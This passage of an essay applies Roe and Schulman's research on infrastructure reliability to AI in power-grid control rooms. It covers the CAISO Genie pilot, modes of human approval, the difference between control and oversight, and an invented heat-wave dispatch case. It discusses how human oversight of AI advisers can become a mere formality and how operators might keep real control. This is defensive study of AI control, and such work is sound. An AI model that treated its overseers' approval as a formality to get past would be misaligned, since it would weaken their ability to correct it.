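Roe and Schulman next applied these ideas to a possible future magnitude 9 earthquake in the Cascadia subduction zone, off the coast of Oregon and Washington. For *The Centrality of Restoration Resilience Across Interconnected Critical Infrastructures for Emergency Management*, published in 2025, they interviewed 47 emergency managers, infrastructure managers and operators in the two states. The study covered water, electricity, roads and telecommunications. A first round of interviews led to an interim report in 2022, and a smaller second round focused on how these services could help restore one another.

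The interviewees expected damage far beyond anything they had handled. When asked what they would do first, one water district manager began, "If I'm still alive". Many did not know how much of their staff would be able to work. They talked readily about bridges collapsing but said less about which other services would fail as a result. Roe and Schulman argue that the more detailed a scenario is, the less likely events are to follow it. They criticize exercises in restarting the grid after a total blackout for assuming the equipment is still intact.

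The best evidence that improvisation can work comes from smaller disasters. During the Labor Day wildfires of 2020, a fire approached a substation that served the cities of Eugene and Salem. In Roe and Schulman's 2023 article, an operations manager at a transmission company recalls warning firefighters that a few million people could lose power. The firefighters had not known that the substation was critical and had been giving priority to other fires. They sent teams to burn off the surrounding brush, bulldozers built a bank of earth around the site, and the substation survived.

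In another case, an ice storm cut power to four water treatment plants that had only two backup generators available. Staff from the region's water providers drove to gas stations and bought whatever diesel they could find to keep the generators running.

From accounts like these, Roe and Schulman conclude that people on the front line often reach a clear, shared view of what is urgent and what each service needs. Senior officials may not realize how accurate that view is, and may see improvisation as a loss of accountability or as interference with their own job of setting priorities.

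The officials' worry deserves more weight than this implies. A local team that saves its own substation may be taking crews from a place that needs them more, and may have no way of knowing it. Interviews probably also overrepresent successful improvisations, since people remember them and are glad to describe them. The authors accept that no improvisation is certain to work. Their evidence supports giving frontline staff freedom to improvise, but it cannot show how often those staff would choose well after an earthquake on this scale.

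Their main recommendation is that infrastructure operators prepare together. They propose joint planning, tabletop exercises in which staff from different services talk through an emergency, and shared exercises in improvisation. These are meant to help people discover latent interconnections before a disaster reveals them. They are also meant to help people get to know one another, because, as one interviewee said, "I never want to meet someone for the first time in an emergency".

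Roe and Schulman also want spare parts stored across the region, and critical parts and software that work in more than one organization's system. They ask each state to create a governor's commission on restoring connected services, and to consider tax incentives and regulatory requirements for private companies to take part.

Operators need practice because they may have to switch to manual control. Water operators do so where possible when both outside and backup power fail, but a water supply manager told the researchers that many staff could not work out a reservoir's level from a pressure reading. Interviewees also asked for more time and administrative support to prepare, and Roe and Schulman warn employers not to dismiss this as a routine complaint. Joint exercises would need the same people who run the services every day, so others would have to cover their shifts.

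## Applying the findings to AI in critical infrastructure, to 2026

Engineers wrote the rules that RTMA and MRTU followed, but operators still lost track of why the software issued some instructions. AI systems that learn from data could make this problem worse, because even their developers may be unable to explain a particular answer. Neither Roe nor Schulman appears to have published a full proposal for overseeing such systems, so most applications of their research to AI are inferences.

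### Roe on software and machine learning

In a 2021 letter in Issues in Science and Technology, *Reliable Infrastructure*, Roe replied to Mikhail Chester, who had asked whether infrastructure can keep up with a rapidly changing world. Roe objected that prematurely introduced "so-called innovative software" had plagued control rooms for decades and forced operators to invent workarounds. He also argued that reliability in real time is "nonfungible", meaning that operators cannot trade it for lower cost when the service is at stake.

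Congress was considering a bank to fund major infrastructure renovation, but Roe wanted something closer to a national academy for reliable infrastructure management, which would match operators' skills to their changing tasks. The letter does not mention AI, but his complaint would apply to an AI product introduced before it is ready.

He was less one-sided in a chapter written with Scott Fortmann-Roe for Le Coze and Antonsen's *Safety in the Digital Age* (2023). They considered the term "AI" largely marketing and discussed machine learning and algorithmic management instead. They write that software developers trade off comprehensibility against features, human operation against automation, stability against improvement, and redundancy against efficiency. People concerned with safety usually favor the first of each pair, while most investment goes to the second. But a system that never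 changes becomes obsolete, and so do its defenses against hackers.

The chapter also gives a reason not to copy the methods of large internet companies. These companies build services that keep running when almost any component fails, and some deliberately break components to test this. A grid operator cannot deliberately cause a cascading blackout as a test.

### AI in control rooms

In 2025, CAISO began piloting Genie, generative AI software that helps staff with outage requests, which are requests from plant owners and utilities to take equipment out of service. CAISO handles hundreds of these a day. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform* (2025) describes the pilot as the first deployment of generative AI by a US grid operator. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that Genie picks out keywords, finds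 similar past outages, points staff to the relevant procedures and drafts nightly summaries.

The supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), consulted more than 200 CAISO staff before building Genie. In July 2025 operators were testing four AI agents, each responsible for one task, and OATI aimed to make the pilot available in CAISO's outage software by December. This piecemeal approach avoids one of Schulman's main objections to MRTU, that CAISO introduced it all at once. As its first measure of success, CAISO planned to check whether Genie reduced the time operators spent reviewing outages, but a faster review is no improvement if it misses a dangerous combination of outages.

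Genie advises staff and does not operate the grid. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* reports that Genie could eventually trigger decisions to reroute power in real time. That would be a much larger step, because an operator can check a doubtful summary against the original document, while rerouting power changes the grid immediately.

Other projects for transmission control rooms also keep AI in an advisory role. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by the US national laboratory NLR, describes an assistant called eGridGPT. One intended use is helping operators handle floods of alarms, which can reach 1,000 an hour. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype tested on a model of the Greek grid. In this prototype, separate software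 blocks any action that would change the system until an operator approves it.

Automatic action by AI has gone further at individual sites. The security company Dragos, in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), reports some early deployments in which AI makes decisions at battery, solar and wind farms. For whole grids, researchers are still working with simulations, as in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026). In February 2026 the US Department of Energy was still asking utilities what they needed from a future control room, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Control Room of the Future* (2026).

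Security agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries have issued joint guidance on AI in industrial control equipment. According to SecurityBuzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology*, the guidance's main point is that AI in this equipment is part of the system that operates a plant or grid, and its failures can damage machinery or cause outages.

### What AI researchers have taken from HRO research

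AI researchers' interest in high-reliability organizations (HROs) goes back to at least 2018. One early example came from the US Navy, which adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. Writers on autonomous weapons concluded that an organization would have to be an HRO to use such systems safely.

More recent work mostly draws on Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who reduced the HRO findings to five principles, including preoccupation with failure and deference to expertise. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses these principles to support stricter standards of evidence in AI safety research. The analogy is reasonable, but it concerns how researchers should think and has little to do with running a control room.

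*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) stretches the principles much further. It presents a group of AI agents as embodying all five, and counts consensus among the agents as deference to expertise. But a vote can overrule the agent with the most expertise, which is the opposite of deferring to it. Voting also offers little protection if the agents learned from similar data and make the same mistake.

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, are more careful. They stress that AI agents lack genuine human experience, so engineers cannot simply copy principles from human organizations. They call an organizational principle constructive if it improves average performance over a set of tasks. That would be a poor test for a grid, because a change could raise the share of successful dispatches from 97 to 99 percent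 and still make a cascading blackout more likely. An average can hide the failures that Roe and Schulman call precluded events.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is the closest match to Roe and Schulman's work. It draws on research into high-reliability organizations (HROs), which found that an organization can sometimes perform safely with unreliable technology if it actively manages the technology's limits. It also recommends that organizations decide in advance which concerns are serious enough to stop an operation, so that staff do not have to argue the case each time.

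### An AI adviser in a heat wave

The following case and its figures are invented. On the third day of a heat wave, an AI adviser proposes plans for the evening, and the shift manager can accept or reject them. As solar output fades, the grid will be 2,000 megawatts short from 6 p.m. until demand eases at 9 p.m.

The batteries hold 3,000 megawatt-hours, enough to cover the whole gap for an hour and a half. A neighboring state has agreed to send 2,000 megawatts from 7:30 p.m. Two gas plants could together supply 1,000 megawatts for an extra $150,000. They take 90 minutes to start, so the shift manager must order them by 4:30 p.m. to have them running by 6 p.m.

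| | Adviser's plan | Shift manager's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | Off | 1,000 MW from 6 p.m. |
| Battery output, 6 to 7:30 p.m. | 2,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Energy left in batteries at 7:30 p.m. | None | 1,500 MWh |
| Shortage if the imports fail | 2,000 MW for 90 minutes | None |

The adviser's plan is defensible. The adviser estimates from several years of records that the imports have a 0.2 percent chance of failing. If each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $10,000, a failure would cost $30 million. The expected loss is therefore $60,000, less than half the cost of starting the gas plants.

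But the heat wave also covers the neighboring state, which may need the power itself. If the true chance of failure is 5 percent, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the gas plants are well worth their cost. The two plans break even at 0.5 percent, and the records contain too few evenings like this one to show whether the true chance is higher or lower.

The shift manager can see the problem without following the adviser's whole calculation, but the adviser has to show that its plan depends on the imports and let the manager see what happens without them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents that covers power systems, similarly holds that operators need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation. A fluent explanation that left out the imports would be worse than none, because it would make the manager more confident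 without reason.

The adviser should also show the deadline for each alternative. If a plan arrives at 4:28 p.m., dispatchers have only two minutes to call the neighboring control room before it is too late to have the gas plants ready by 6. Managers could also agree before the summer that one dispatcher's doubt about imports is enough to start the plants. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends making this kind of decision in advance.

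If the shift manager accepts the plan and the imports fail, staff can switch off the adviser at 7:30 p.m. But that will not recharge the batteries, and gas plants told to start then would not be ready until 9. Taking back control helps little if the automated plan has already used up the alternatives, which is Roe and Schulman's point about losing options. A control room should therefore judge an adviser partly by the options its plans leave open.

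Staff must also be able to work without the adviser. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a proposal for chemical plants, would require companies to prove that people can still run a plant when its AI is impaired or they no longer trust it. Grid operators could show this by dispatching without the adviser for a shift on a mild day. They would need a simulator to practice for a heat wave, because nobody would switch off a useful tool during a real one as a test.

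Skills are the hardest of these to protect, because nobody notices them fading while the adviser works well. The shift manager doubted the imports after years of seeing how heat spreads across state lines. A dispatcher who has spent three summers approving the adviser's plans may never learn to question such imports. Dispatchers could protect their skills by writing their own plan before they see the adviser's, at least on some days.

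AI could also help train operators. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) point out that expert operators have little time to mentor newcomers, and suggest that an AI assistant could help trainees explore grid behavior in simulations. Trainees would probably learn more by testing their own ideas this way than by reading the assistant's answer.

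### Approval, oversight and control

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four ways of combining people and AI in critical infrastructure. The last column of the table applies each to the invented case.

| Mode | What people do | Sharma and Pursiainen's example | In the heat wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds | Batteries correct sudden changes in frequency |
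| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation | The adviser dispatches plants unless the manager stops it |
| Human in the loop | Approve each major action | Restoring service | The manager approves the evening plan |
| Human in command | Set goals and limits | Managing a crisis | Managers forbid plans that empty the batteries before 9 p.m. |

The invented adviser keeps a human in the loop, but the manager's approval is a much stronger safeguard at 4:30 p.m. than at 7:30. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that a system may need to switch between modes, and would base the choice on factors such as risk, the consequences of error, the time available and the mental load on staff. Roe and Schulman's research suggests also considering how many options operators have left. An adviser might dispatch plants on its own while reserves are ample, then need approval for any plan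 that would use up the last alternative.

Sharma and Pursiainen favor human command in a crisis because leaders must answer politically and legally for difficult trade-offs. But Roe and Schulman found that senior people who step in during a crisis can get in the operators' way. The two views are compatible if leaders set limits beforehand and leave operators to work within them, but they conflict if "human in command" means that a governor starts directing the control room during the crisis.

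Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a different distinction, between control and oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is mostly governance or later review, and it can prevent a failure only if someone also has control. In the invented case, the ban on emptying the batteries and the manager's decision at 4:30 p.m. are both control, while a review the next morning is oversight.

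By this definition, most of what Roe and Schulman observed at CAISO was control, so their research is more useful for designing a shift manager's job than for designing an audit or a regulator.

Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person in the loop may provide only "a veneer of human oversight" if their job is to approve what a computer has already decided. Software like that of Mylonas and colleagues can guarantee that somebody approves an action, but not that the person had the time, knowledge and alternatives to refuse. A control room could check whether staff can refuse in practice by recording how often they reject the adviser's plans, and by occasionally giving them a plan known to be bad in a simulator to see whether they notice.

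### How far the comparison holds

Some safety researchers would object to starting from reliability. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) relies on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a facial recognition system can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority.

This is a good objection to treating an accurate model as a safe one. It applies less to Roe and Schulman, who include safety in their definition of reliability and apply that definition to a whole service. Even so, safety and uninterrupted supply can conflict. A power line that stays in service through a windstorm keeps customers supplied but may start a wildfire, and an adviser that considered only uninterrupted supply would recommend keeping the line on.

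A more serious problem is that people overseeing advanced AI may lack advantages that grid operators have. Grid operators know the physics of their grid, see the effect of most instructions within minutes, and can usually reverse them. Someone overseeing an AI system that conducts research or writes software may not understand how it works, and may discover an error only months later, when it is too late to undo.

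An operator can check an AI system's plan without understanding the system. A standard power-flow calculation shows whether a plan would overload a line, whether a person or an AI system produced it. This is a strong argument for using AI first on tasks whose results people can test independently.

But such a check covers only what is in the grid model. Roe and Schulman describe firefighters setting firebreaks beneath transmission lines, and smoke from the fires can short out the lines. A plan that depended on one of them could pass every electrical test and still fail. To foresee this, someone would have to know what the firefighters intended, which is again the problem of latent interconnections.

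The reply is also of little use for AI outside such settings. Manheim and Homewood point out that control depends on a known system and enough feedback. Without those, overseers would be outside their domain of competence from the start, so Roe and Schulman's work gives them reasons to hold back but not a method of oversight.

AI may also come to outperform operators in unfamiliar conditions, where Roe and Schulman put the most faith in human skill. Requiring a person's approval could then make the grid less reliable. A defender of human approval can answer that AI alone should be compared with AI checked by a person. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety depends on the chance that the person and the AI fail together, and favors using AI as a parallel check on people's work instead of a replacement for it.

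How much an operator's review reduces errors depends on whether the operator and the AI fail independently. A column in RTO Insider calls advice that is right nine times in ten an unacceptable risk when operators are switching equipment. At that accuracy, if an operator independently catches 95 percent of the bad advice, one recommendation in 200 causes an error. If the data that misled the AI also mislead the operator half the time, the error rate rises to one in 20. Dispatchers who form their own view from separate information are therefore a better safeguard than dispatchers who study the AI's screen more closely.

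A manager's approval becomes less valuable as the AI improves. Suppose the heat-wave adviser produced one disastrous plan in 10,000, and a manager caught 95 percent of those but also rejected one good plan in 100. Over 10,000 plans, the manager would save an average of $28.5 million by preventing blackouts, and the wrong rejections would cost $15 million in unnecessary gas. Approval would be worth having unless the adviser's error rate fell below about one in 20,000.

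That result assumes the manager has a safe alternative, and in unfamiliar conditions there may be none. The manager's plan could then be the dangerous one, which strengthens the case for relying on a better AI system. To find out whether the system is better, a grid operator could run it alongside the control room through several real emergencies, without letting it act, and compare its plans with what the staff did. A simulator alone would not be enough because it includes only the surprises its designers thought of. If the AI system kept doing better, people should stop approving individual dispatches and concentrate on setting limits, watching for problems outside the grid model and staying able to take over.
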